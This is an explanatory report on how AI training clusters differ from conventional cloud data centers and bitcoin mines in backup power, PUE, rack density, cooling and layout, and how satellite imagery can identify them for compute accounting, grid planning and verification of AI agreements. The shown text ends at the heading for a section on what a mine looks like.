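# Telling AI training clusters apart from conventional cloud sites and bitcoin mines

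## Three kinds of computing site and what each is built to do

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Most data centers are conventional cloud sites, with general-purpose servers that store files, serve websites and run business software. An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job, and an AI campus is a site with one or more clusters. A bitcoin mine is a site full of single-purpose machines that repeat one calculation to earn bitcoin, a digital currency.

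The three kinds of site can look alike from outside, as large, plain buildings that use as much electricity as a town and release nearly all of it as heat. They differ first in what their operators sell, which determines which chips each operator buys and how much it will spend to avoid an outage.

### What each operator sells, and what an outage costs

A network of computers keeps the record of bitcoin payments, and mining companies compete to extend that record by guessing solutions to a mathematical puzzle. Whoever solves it first receives new bitcoin. The guessing is called hashing, and miners do it on ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that compute only this one function. No customer waits for the output. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for grid engineers from the Energy Systems Integration Group, describes the business as a way of turning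 energy into money with as little non-mining equipment as possible. Most miners therefore buy neither batteries nor backup generators.

Each guess is independent of the last, so a mine that loses power loses no work, only the income from the hours it is idle. The investment firm VanEck (2025) put the break-even electricity price of a 2022-era mining machine at 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2025, down from about 12 cents a year before. The break-even price is roughly what the machine earned per kilowatt-hour, so a mine running 100 megawatts (MW) of these machines took in about $7,700 an hour. When power cost more than 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the operator did better by switching off. Meier and colleagues report that most miners do switch off when power costs more than mining earns, and a mine can typically return to normal operation within 20 minutes.

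A conventional cloud site is built to stay available, because its customers' shops, payrolls and databases stop working when its servers go down. The servers run mainly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. Contracts often oblige the operator to keep the servers running for a minimum share of the time, so the site has batteries to carry the load for the first minutes of a power cut and generators to take over after that. Meier and colleagues give typical battery times of one to two minutes at the largest companies' sites, five minutes at other cloud and shared sites, and 10 to 15 minutes where the customers are financial firms.

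The expense makes sense because outages are costly. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators who had suffered a significant outage in the past three years what the worst one cost, including lost business and damage to reputation. Of the 77 who answered, 71% said at least $100,000 and 19% said more than $1 million. The sample is small and the operators estimated their own losses, but no miner faces losses of that kind from an hour without power. A discount on electricity also can't persuade a cloud operator to switch off, because the computing earns far more than the grid would pay for the pause.

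AI clusters are used for training, which creates or improves a model, and inference, which runs a finished model for users. Both rely on GPUs (graphics processing units, which perform many calculations in parallel) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. In a large training run, thousands of these chips work in sync, so one broken machine can halt them all. Developers therefore save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, at regular intervals. After a stop, the software reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since.

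Training clusters need to save checkpoints of their progress regularly because large runs are often interrupted. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, reports an average of one interruption every three hours during Meta's 54-day training of Llama 3. Failures are more frequent on bigger clusters. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) showing that, at about that number of chips, a failure occurs roughly every 18 minutes and stalls the whole job for about 10 minutes. The same figures give a checkpoint every 100 steps, at about 20 seconds per step, or one every 33 minutes. A plain save-and-restart scheme would therefore usually hit another failure before the next save, so engineers are working on ways to replace broken machines without restarting the whole job.

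An operator whose software already handles frequent failures has little reason to buy batteries against a rare power cut. Meier and colleagues conclude that at sites devoted to training, batteries for the computing equipment usually cost more than the progress they would save is worth. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the company's Fairwater AI site near Atlanta has no on-site generation or battery backup for its GPUs. The site relies on the local grid, which Microsoft expects to be up 99.99% of the time, allowing for about 53 minutes of outage a year. A very expensive AI campus can therefore lack generators, like a bitcoin mine, so their absence doesn't prove that a site is a mine.

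But a training run that can resume later can still be expensive to pause. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology*, which explains how it sizes AI sites from public evidence, that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. Spread over 41 months, roughly how long operators in the Uptime Institute survey keep a server, that comes to around $87,000 of wasted hardware for each idle hour at a 100 MW cluster. (AI chips may stay in use longer, which would lower the figure.) The 100 MW mine forgoes $7,700 an hour. An AI operator therefore has good reason to keep running through a price spike that would shut a mine, even though the work would survive the pause. Meier and colleagues seem inconsistent on this point, since they call training a promising source of flexibility for the grid in their main text but rate its flexibility low in an appendix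 table.

Inference is closer to the cloud business than training is, because users are waiting for answers and a checkpoint can't keep the service running during an outage. A campus that expects to serve users as well as train models therefore has more reason to install full backup power, and many AI sites have rows of diesel generators.

### Power, and how to convert it into computing

Power is the usual measure for comparing sites, because outsiders can estimate it from cooling equipment, permits and grid records. Facility power, which companies often call gross power, is the electrical capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Companies do not always make clear in press releases which figure they are giving.

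Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, links the two:

PUE = total energy the facility uses ÷ energy its computing equipment uses

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached a computer. The Uptime Institute survey found an average of 1.52 in 2026. Google reported 1.09 across its own sites in 2025, and some miners told Meier and colleagues they manage about 1.04. These gaps matter when an observer knows only the size of the grid connection. With 100 MW of facility power, a mine at 1.04 runs about 96 MW of machines, while a conventional site at the survey average runs about 66 MW.

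PUE is normally an annual average. For capacity, Epoch AI uses what it calls peak PUE, the ratio when everything is running at full power. Its default is 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

For example, Epoch AI listed OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 288 MW of facility power in March 2026, when two of its buildings were running. Dividing by 1.4 gives 206 MW of IT power. Some of that goes to the servers' ordinary processors and memory and to the network between servers, rather than to the AI chips. On Epoch AI's ratios for a recent Nvidia system, facility power is 2.44 times what the GPUs draw, which leaves about 118 MW for the GPUs at Abilene.

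Megawatts do not measure computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent, one unit being the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI adds up the peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low-precision arithmetic common in AI) for all the chips at a site, then divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second. Abilene's total in March was 5.04 × 10²⁰ per second, or about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Mistaking the 288 MW for IT power would give about 356,000, which is about 100,000 too high.

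The type of chip matters as much as what the power figure measures. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity (1,112,000 H100-equivalents). The power figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

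Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Rack density is the power one rack draws, in kilowatts. A modern AI rack draws roughly ten times as much as a conventional one.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Someone looking at a large, hot building may want to know whether it is a data center, whether it holds AI chips, or whether those chips are training a model. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence that settles one often doesn't help answer the others.

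Whether a bitcoin mine counts as a data center is partly a matter of definition. Meier and colleagues cover mining in its own chapter, apart from data centers, but list it under "Data Centers and Computational Load" in their appendix. In this report, "data center" does not include bitcoin mines.

Even after a site has been identified as a data center, it can remain unclear whether it holds AI chips. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Many similar buildings run ordinary cloud services.

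Whether a site is training models is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because the same chips can do training or other AI work and can switch between them. Microsoft calls Fairwater a departure from traditional cloud design and says the layout suits training frontier models. But it also says it designed the site for a range of AI work, and it links Fairwater to its other sites so that jobs can move among them. Even a sharp photograph of such a campus can't show what the chips were doing that day.

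Epoch AI's working definition of an AI data center is one or more buildings that are near each other (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. The chips may train models, serve users or run experiments, and the buildings need not share a network. An AI data center in this sense may therefore contain several clusters, or buildings that never work on the same job, so its total capacity in H100-equivalents may exceed what its largest possible training run could use.

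A single campus can also hold two or all three kinds of computing. Some sites mix conventional and AI computing, and a mining company that converts its halls to AI one at a time will mine bitcoin in some while running AI chips in others.

Ownership is just as complicated, because the buildings' owner, their operator, the chips' owner and the chips' user may be four separate firms. Much of this comes from hosting, in which one company supplies the building, power and cooling for another company's chips. At Abilene, the developer is Crusoe, which once mined bitcoin; Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its database and a user for only 71, and it grades each name as confident, likely or speculative. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* records two new buildings under construction on the Fairwater campus near Atlanta, and their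 tenant may or may not be Microsoft. Outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computing inside a finished site, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

### Who needs the distinction

Anyone counting the world's AI computing needs to tell these sites apart, because a count based on power figures will be wrong if some of that power is used for something else. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, mistaking one 100 MW bitcoin mine for an AI campus would add almost 90,000 nonexistent H100-equivalents. The count is also far from complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes an initial set of 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the AI computing in operation worldwide, with a range of 30% to 79%.

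Grid planners care more about how a site's load behaves than about its chips. Bitcoin mines stop drawing power when electricity prices rise, while demand at conventional cloud sites mostly holds steady. An AI training run can stop without warning, suddenly cutting a large block of demand. If planners model a site as the wrong type, the reserves they hold will not match its load.

Several proposed international agreements on AI would limit or monitor the training of the most powerful models by controlling the chips. Undeclared sites are the hard case for such agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, they can monitor only the computing that members choose to disclose. They judge that satellites can find most facilities of about 10 MW and up, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is trying to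 hide them. Power records are less useful on their own, because a steady 10 MW load could come from an AI cluster, a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes barring AI chips from sharing a data center with any other kind of computing, because other power-hungry work in the same building would defeat checks that rely on the site's total power draw.

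## What engineering design predicts about power density, cooling and layout

The machines inside a site limit what its owner can build around them, so we can predict much about how an AI cluster or a bitcoin mine should look, even though total power alone can't distinguish the two. AI chips need short cables, so operators pack them tightly, which makes the heat hard to remove. Mining machines barely need to communicate, and their owners avoid paying for anything that doesn't mine.

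### Rack density

A conventional rack draws roughly 10 kW. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, give 7–10 kW, and Meier and colleagues give 10–15 kW. The industry average is rising mainly because of a few very dense sites. Dubie, reporting on the Uptime Institute survey for the trade outlet Network World, gives an average above 11 kW for 2026. Without the densest sites, the average was 7.8 kW, up from 7.5 kW a year earlier.

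AI racks draw far more power than conventional ones. Nvidia's NVL72 design puts 72 GPUs in one rack, and Microsoft says the racks at its Fairwater site near Atlanta draw about 140 kW each. In its planning guide for operators, Nvidia allows 227 kW for a rack of Vera Rubin, its 2026 system, at the highest power setting. That figure is for sizing cables and pipes, and the actual draw can be lower. According to DCD's *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, the company plans a rack of about 600 kW for the second half of 2027.

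Operators can also spread AI servers across more racks. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* fits eight Rubin servers into a standard rack, for about 225 kW, but allows for fewer where a building can't support that much. A rack with one such server would draw about 28 kW, which is not unusual, since nearly a quarter of the operators in the Uptime survey have some racks above 30 kW. Racks of 50 kW or more are rarer, and Bizo and Davis, also of the Uptime Institute, found that 13% of operators had one in 2026. A 140 kW rack is therefore almost certainly full of AI chips, while a 25 kW rack could hold either AI or conventional servers.

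### What 100 MW of each kind takes up

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power. Dividing by the power of each rack or machine gives the number it can run:

| Equipment | Power of each | Number for 100 MW | Floor for the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional racks | 10 kW | 10,000 | 25,000 m² |
| AI racks (NVL72 class) | 100 kW | 1,000 | 2,500 m² |
| AI racks (Vera Rubin) | 227 kW | about 440 | 1,100 m² |
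| Mining machines | 3.5 kW | about 29,000 | 4,800 m² |

The floor areas are rough estimates based on an assumed 2.5 m² per rack, including its share of the aisles. For the mine, the assumed layout is machines stacked six shelves high, with 25 cm of shelf per machine and 4 m from one row of shelves to the next. The 3.5 kW figure is about the power draw of an Antminer S21, which Meier and colleagues list as a common model.

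On these assumptions, conventional servers need ten times as much floor space as the AI racks, but the mine needs only about twice as much, because a mining machine draws a lot of power for its size. An S21 measures about 40 by 20 by 29 cm and draws roughly 150 kW per cubic meter. An NVL72 rack at 140 kW draws about 130 kW per cubic meter, based on Epoch AI's rack dimensions, and a conventional rack about 9. Power density can therefore distinguish AI sites from conventional cloud sites but not from mines.

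Real sites show that mines and AI clusters can have power per building of the same order of magnitude. The mining company Riot Platforms has 700 MW in seven buildings at Rockdale, Texas, or about 100 MW per building, while the first two buildings at the Abilene AI site used about 144 MW of facility power each. The mine has more power per acre. Riot Platforms gives Rockdale's area as 200 acres, or 3.5 MW per acre, while Abilene's 875 acres would have about 1.4 MW per acre even at the site's planned 1.2 GW. Acreage is weak evidence, though, because it mostly reflects how much land a company bought.

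Roof area is also a weaker sign than the table suggests, because racks fill only a small part of an AI building. Epoch AI cites a blueprint showing that one Abilene building covers 484,960 square feet, or about 45,000 m². The building's share of the campus's IT power in March 2026 was about 103 MW, so by the estimate above its racks would need only about 2,500 m². The rest presumably goes to electrical rooms, network and storage equipment, pipes and corridors, and much of that space grows with the megawatts rather than with the number of racks. A conventional building of the same power would have ten times as many racks, but if it needed the same extra space, it would cover about 67,500 m², only one and a half times the area of the Abilene building.

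Some buildings were never sized for their racks at all. SpaceXAI's first Colossus cluster sits in a former appliance factory of 785,000 square feet.

Power per building is a better way to tell AI sites from cloud sites. Meta (2025) says that one of its older data center buildings has power in the low tens of megawatts. In 2023 it designed a cluster of 24,000 H100 chips to use all the power that one building could supply. To reach 129,000 H100s, it had to empty five buildings of their ordinary servers. By Epoch AI's figures, one Abilene building has about as much computing capacity as those five.

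### How the heat gets out

Air or water has to carry the heat away from the chips. The amount carried is

heat removed = heat capacity × volume flow × temperature rise

Heat capacity here means the energy needed to warm one cubic meter of a substance by one degree. It is about 1.2 kilojoules for air and 4,180 for water, so water carries about 3,500 times as much heat in the same volume.

If the coolant warms by 10°C as it passes through the rack, a 10 kW rack needs 0.8 cubic meters of air per second, which is a gentle draft across its front. A 140 kW rack needs almost 12 cubic meters per second, which means air moving at about 9 meters per second through the same opening. Water can remove the same heat at 3.3 liters per second, which fits in a modest pipe, so the densest AI racks use liquid cooling.

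At such a site, the heat first passes into cold plates, metal plates that sit directly on the chips and have coolant running through channels inside them. DataCenterNews describes Nvidia's coolant as three parts water to one part propylene glycol, a common antifreeze. The warmed coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers the heat to a separate loop of facility water without mixing the two liquids. Pumps then move the facility water to equipment that releases the heat outdoors.

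Several kinds of equipment can do that last step. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans and no refrigeration, so it works only while the outside air is colder than the water. An air-cooled chiller adds refrigeration, so it can cool water below the air temperature. A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to a cooling tower, which uses a lot of water because it cools by evaporation. DataCenterNews reports Nvidia's figure of roughly 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year for a conventional cooling-tower system, compared with almost none for dry coolers in a favorable climate.

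The cooling equipment a site needs depends on how warm its coolant can be. Vera Rubin racks accept coolant at 45°C, hotter than the outdoor air almost everywhere. Nvidia's guide says that a site in Ireland may need to supplement its dry coolers only in the hottest part of the year. A site in Arizona may need to do so for much of the year, and may need chillers in the worst heat. Meta earlier chose 30°C water for its AI buildings, according to DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*, and Texas summers are regularly hotter than that. New AI campuses will therefore probably have fewer chillers than those of 2024 and 2025. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that 45°C cooling often removes the need for a chiller.

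Conventional servers use air for the first step of cooling. Small fans inside each server pull cool air over the chips, and the hot air goes to an air handler, where it passes over coils of cold water. The water carries the heat to a chiller or cooling tower outside. Some operators skip the coils and bring in outdoor air. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes outdoor-air cooling for the conventional servers at the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with water added only on the hottest days. At the top of the range, cooling takes 30% to 40% of a data center's electricity, according to Meier and colleagues.

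Most bitcoin mines don't use refrigeration. Fans draw outside air in through one wall, the machines heat it, and it leaves through the opposite wall or the roof. This lets some miners reach a PUE of about 1.04. At that PUE, a mine with 100 MW of machines uses only about 4 MW for everything else, while an AI site with the same IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 would need 40 MW for cooling and losses.

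Air cooling is cheap but needs large wall openings. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, a 100 MW mine needs about 5,600 cubic meters of air per second. At an intake speed of 2 meters per second, that takes 2,800 m² of openings, or 700 meters of wall with openings 4 meters high. Air-cooled mines should therefore be long and narrow, or split into many small units. Meier and colleagues describe two common designs, warehouse-style buildings and self-contained containers.

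An AI site with dry coolers moves just as much air for the same heat and temperature rise, but the air flows through outdoor equipment and never enters the building. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin uses 172 fans, each 20 feet across, mounted on long "fins" beside the data center.

### Why liquid cooling is hard to see

Cold plates, coolant pipes and distribution units are all indoors. An outside observer sees only the outdoor cooling equipment, which can be identical for air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers. A row of chillers may be cooling water for cold plates or for ordinary air handlers. Epoch AI reasonably claims only that a building with many giant chillers beside it is probably a data center.

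Liquid cooling can also be invisible from outside. In air-assisted liquid cooling, coolant carries heat from the chips to a radiator in the same hall, and the building's existing air system removes it from there. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Previews New Data Center Design for an AI-Powered Future* notes that this needs no piping from outside cooling sources. Meta used the method to put recent Nvidia systems into older buildings that had no liquid cooling. Each group of six racks has two with GPUs, which draw about 140 kW in total, and four filled with cooling equipment, so the average is only about 23 kW per rack. Microsoft has likewise fitted heat exchangers for AI servers in many of its existing data centers. Neither the outdoor cooling equipment nor the average rack density shows that such a building contains AI chips.

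Some mines use liquid cooling, so a mine can also be mistaken for an AI campus. In immersion cooling, the machines sit in tanks of a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, and pumps carry the heat to outdoor radiators. Riot Platforms uses immersion for 200 of its 700 MW at Rockdale. Other machines have water running through plates on their chips. A liquid-cooled mine doesn't need long walls of air intakes, and its outdoor radiators do the same job as the dry coolers of an AI campus.

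This resemblance will grow as AI sites switch from chillers to dry coolers. Large AI operators have mostly preferred cold plates to immersion. Meta considered immersion for its new buildings but rejected it as too hard to operate at scale, according to DCD. Immersion tanks would therefore be a useful clue, but they are indoors, where outside observers can't see them.

### Batteries and generators

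Conventional cloud sites have both batteries and generators, and most mines have neither. For AI data centers, Meier and colleagues list backup generation as standard and batteries as optional.

Generators are easier to see than batteries. Supplying 140 MW of facility power (100 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4) takes about 47 diesel generators of 3 MW each, before any spares. Generators in such numbers usually stand in rows outside the building. Batteries are mostly indoors, and in some newer designs they are inside the racks.

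AI sites vary more than the summary by Meier and colleagues implies. At Fairwater Atlanta, where the GPUs have neither kind of backup, Microsoft also left out the second power feed that servers in a conventional site normally have. By contrast, Epoch AI found plans for 238 emergency diesel generators at one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic. Huang and colleagues describe batteries and generators as typical of AI data centers. The GB200 edition of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* also recommends a site with no single point of failure, which in practice means backup power.

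Full backup power therefore seems to be more common, probably because many campuses serve users as well as train models. Even a training site without general backup needs some batteries because, as Meier and colleagues point out, the storage holding its checkpoints has to survive a power outage.

Large batteries don't show that a site has backup power for its GPUs, because they may be there to smooth swings in power draw. The draw of a training run can swing sharply within seconds, and Microsoft has installed energy storage at Fairwater Atlanta to smooth those swings. Gas turbines are also ambiguous, since they may be a site's main power supply rather than backup. Abilene's first power came from on-site gas generation.

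Rows of diesel generators are good evidence against a mine, though they don't separate AI from cloud.

### Short cables and the shape of the building

AI racks are dense because their GPUs need fast links to each other. The GPUs in a training run exchange results constantly, and each has to wait for the slowest. Inside an NVL72 rack, copper links give each of the 72 GPUs 1.8 terabytes per second. Between racks, Microsoft's network at Fairwater gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second, roughly a tenth as much. Copper can carry signals at the faster rate only over a meter or two, so to put more GPUs on the fast links, Nvidia has to fit them into the same cabinet, which makes the cabinet harder to cool.

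The same pressure acts on the whole building, but more weakly. Microsoft arranged the racks at Fairwater on two stories so that each can connect to racks above and below as well as beside it. A thousand racks at 2.5 m² each fill a square 50 meters on a side. Split between two floors, they fill a 35-meter square on each, which shortens the longest straight cable runs by almost 30%, ignoring the few meters between floors. Light in fiber covers the 15 meters saved in about 75 billionths of a second, a small gain for any one message. Microsoft says the shorter cables also improve reliability and lower cost.

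Supporting equipment has its own space. In technical notes on Fairwater, Lockwood identifies a long, single-story building for storage and ordinary processors at the Wisconsin site, and a separate cooling plant with two fins. Microsoft says the storage systems are five football fields long. A compact two-story hall next to a long, low building and a very large cooling plant is distinctive. Two stories alone are weak evidence, since cloud companies also build upward where land is expensive.

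Meta already had a standard H-shaped building, and its older regions each consist of five or more of them. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* records one of these buildings, half-built, in Temple, Texas, in February 2023. By April, Meta had demolished it to make room for a new design. The first two replacement buildings have 76 MW of IT power each, well above the low tens of megawatts in the older ones.

Alan Duong, Meta's head of data center engineering, told DCD that the new rows would be two to nine times as dense as the old ones, reaching perhaps 400–500 kW per row at most. Fairwater Atlanta's rows draw 1,360 kW, so even a design made for AI can soon be low-density by comparison. Meta also removed layers of electrical equipment between the transformer and the row, and expected the buildings to cost 31% less and take half as long to build. @Scale's *Next Gen Data Center Design*, Meta's summary,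 describes fewer but denser racks and a smaller footprint for the same capacity.

The new design also serves conventional computing. Duong said Meta had considered dedicated AI buildings but chose a blend, with liquid cooling for GPUs and air cooling for ordinary servers. About 95% of the company's infrastructure was still doing conventional work at the time, and training needs data storage nearby. Someone who recognizes the new building from above has good reason to think it holds AI chips, but can't assume that they use all of its power.

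Older buildings can't safely be assumed to be conventional cloud sites either. An engineer on an earlier Meta supercomputer, quoted in DCD's *Meta details AI data center redesign that led to facilities being scrapped*, said that airflow-based cooling was not adequate for large-scale training. Meta still went on to build its 129,000-GPU cluster in five ordinary data centers, within months. Its one-gigawatt Prometheus cluster is spread across several traditional buildings, some weatherproof tents and leased space nearby. These cases are the most serious problem for identifying sites by their design, because engineering principles predict what a company will build when it has an empty site and time to plan, but AI companies in a hurry use whatever space has power.

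Each machine in a bitcoin mine needs only a low-bandwidth data connection, so cable length hardly matters and the owner can arrange the machines to suit the airflow and the transformers. Meier and colleagues describe a simple electrical chain that steps the transmission voltage down to about 34,500 volts and then to the 416/240 volts the machines use, with no batteries in between.

The internal network is also the feature most relevant to whether a site can train large models. A finished model can usually serve users from one rack or a few, while a large training run needs fast links among thousands. Two halls with the same racks and cooling could differ mainly in the switches and fiber between the racks, which no one can see from outside. Public records sometimes show the cables that leave the site.

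### The predicted signs

These are the signs to expect at a typical site of each kind. "Partly" means an outsider can estimate the feature indirectly, such as from the size of the cooling equipment.

| Sign | Conventional cloud site | AI cluster | Bitcoin mine | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack density | About 7–15 kW | Over 100 kW in new designs; 20–70 kW where operators spread the servers out | No standard racks, but as dense as AI by volume | No |
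| Power per building | Often tens of MW | About 75–150 MW in new designs; tens of MW in reused buildings | Around 100 MW at the largest | Partly |
| Cooling at the chip | Air | Cold plates, often with some air | Air, immersion fluid or water | No |
| Outdoor cooling | Chillers, cooling towers or air intakes | Large banks of chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers | Long walls of air intakes and fans; radiators if liquid-cooled | Yes |
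| PUE | 1.5 on average; about 1.1 at the best | About 1.2–1.4 at full power | About 1.04 at some | No |
| Batteries | Yes | Varies; some only smooth the load | Rarely | Rarely |
| Diesel generators | Yes, in rows | Usually, but none for the GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta | Rarely | Yes |
| Building shape | Repeated standard buildings | Compact halls, sometimes on two stories, with separate storage and cooling buildings | Long sheds or rows of containers | Yes |
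| Internal network | Ordinary | Fast links among thousands of chips | Minimal | No |

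## What satellite and aerial photographs show

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a site with a news story, a company announcement or an entry in someone else's database, and turns to images once it has at least a town or county to search. It then checks the area in Google Earth and in free, frequent images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. If it finds nothing, it goes back to documents for a more precise address. It also finds some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

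How much an image shows depends on its resolution, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers. Sentinel-2's pixels are ten meters wide, which is fine enough to show when a builder clears land or finishes a roof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained image analyst, gives 50 centimeters as the minimum resolution for recognizing a data center's equipment. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or finer for counting the fans on a cooling unit. A fan one meter across spans about three pixels at 30 centimeters but only two at 50, which is too few to show it clearly.

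Recent images this sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Aircraft can capture finer detail, down to centimeters, and photograph a site from an angle. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft need access to the airspace, which a government can refuse if it is hiding something.

### Cooling equipment, generators and a substation

Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, where the site takes power from the grid.

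The cooling equipment stands beside the building or on its roof, as rectangular units with fans on top that look like dark holes in some images. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with a grid of small fans. At Abilene the boxes stand in a row with 24 fans each, which is how Epoch AI identified them. A cooling tower has fewer, much larger fans. Those at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, have two each, 5.5 meters across, so each fan is 11 pixels wide even in an image with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so an observer may see only the towers that serve them.

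Backup generators look like plain shipping containers in evenly spaced rows along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks sticking up. They have no visible fans, which is how the Federation of American Scientists tells them apart from chillers. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger, and their exhaust stacks look like circles from above.

A substation in the United States is a flat gray lot with transformers, thin steel frames and cables. Substations may be harder to spot elsewhere, because Chinese operators often put the equipment inside a rectangular building with only the cables showing, and operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also keep it indoors. A substation next to a data center may belong to a neighboring site.

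Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because it also gives an estimate of power. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The estimate is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling also has to remove. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power.

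One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

Most estimates are less exact, because the same cooling unit can have half or twice the predicted capacity depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. The researchers had tuned the model on some of those figures, so it is probably less accurate than this range suggests. They expect about 80% of estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

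### What the three features rule out

A data center and a warehouse can both be huge buildings with flat, pale roofs. The Federation of American Scientists advises that if only trucks and loading bays are visible around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse. A factory may well have a substation and some cooling, but it would be unusual for it to also have long rows of generators and a lot of cooling.

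Building size also helps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW computing site can fit in about 2,000 m², so a bank of towers beside a building that small is suspicious. Air-cooled chillers are weaker evidence because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have them.

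Conventional cloud sites usually have the same three features, so these features can't be used to tell them apart from AI clusters. Epoch AI claims only that the combination distinguishes AI data centers from buildings such as warehouses and factories.

### Narrowing it down to AI

AI racks use far more power than conventional ones, so an AI building should have more cooling for its size. But racks fill so little of the floor that an Abilene building probably has only about 1.5 times as much power per square meter as a conventional one. Because the cooling estimate can be off by a factor of 1.4, cooling is convincing evidence of AI use only if a building has far more of it than a conventional one of the same size would need.

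The date of construction is easier to establish. A series of Sentinel-2 images shows roughly when the land was bare, when the walls went up and when the roof was finished, and it can be more reliable than the owner's account. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the builders hadn't finished the foundations on April 3, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. (Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," as the study concedes.)

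A recently built site is more likely to hold AI chips, since so much new construction is for AI. Epoch AI therefore mostly limits its database to sites that opened in 2024 or later. It also uses the date to guess which chips are inside. For a Google site running in early 2026 it assumes a mix of the two newest TPU generations, and for a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 it assumes Nvidia's B200. These guesses are reasonable given what each company was buying, but the photographs don't confirm them. A site's age also doesn't settle whether it holds AI chips, since companies are still building conventional data centers and Meta filled five older ones with AI chips.

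The third method is to compare a building with the company's known designs. The *New York Times* had reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and Epoch AI knew that some were in Madison County. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

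*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) applied the same idea to a national list of sites run by the largest cloud companies. Its researchers took locations from commercial records, matched them to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, and checked the results against images with resolutions as fine as 3 centimeters per pixel. The sites were recognizable because companies repeat their designs and use similar campus layouts. The researchers also note that an image may be out of date, an address may belong to a different building on the campus, and a new site may not appear in the images.

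Matching a building to a company's known designs is probably the best way to identify a site's owner from overhead images, but it is much weaker evidence that the site is used for AI. Amazon's standard building can hold either AI chips or ordinary servers, so even a perfect match in Madison County could show only that the site was Amazon's. The method also works only for designs an analyst already knows, so it can't identify a new company or an existing one that has changed its design.

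### What a mine looks like

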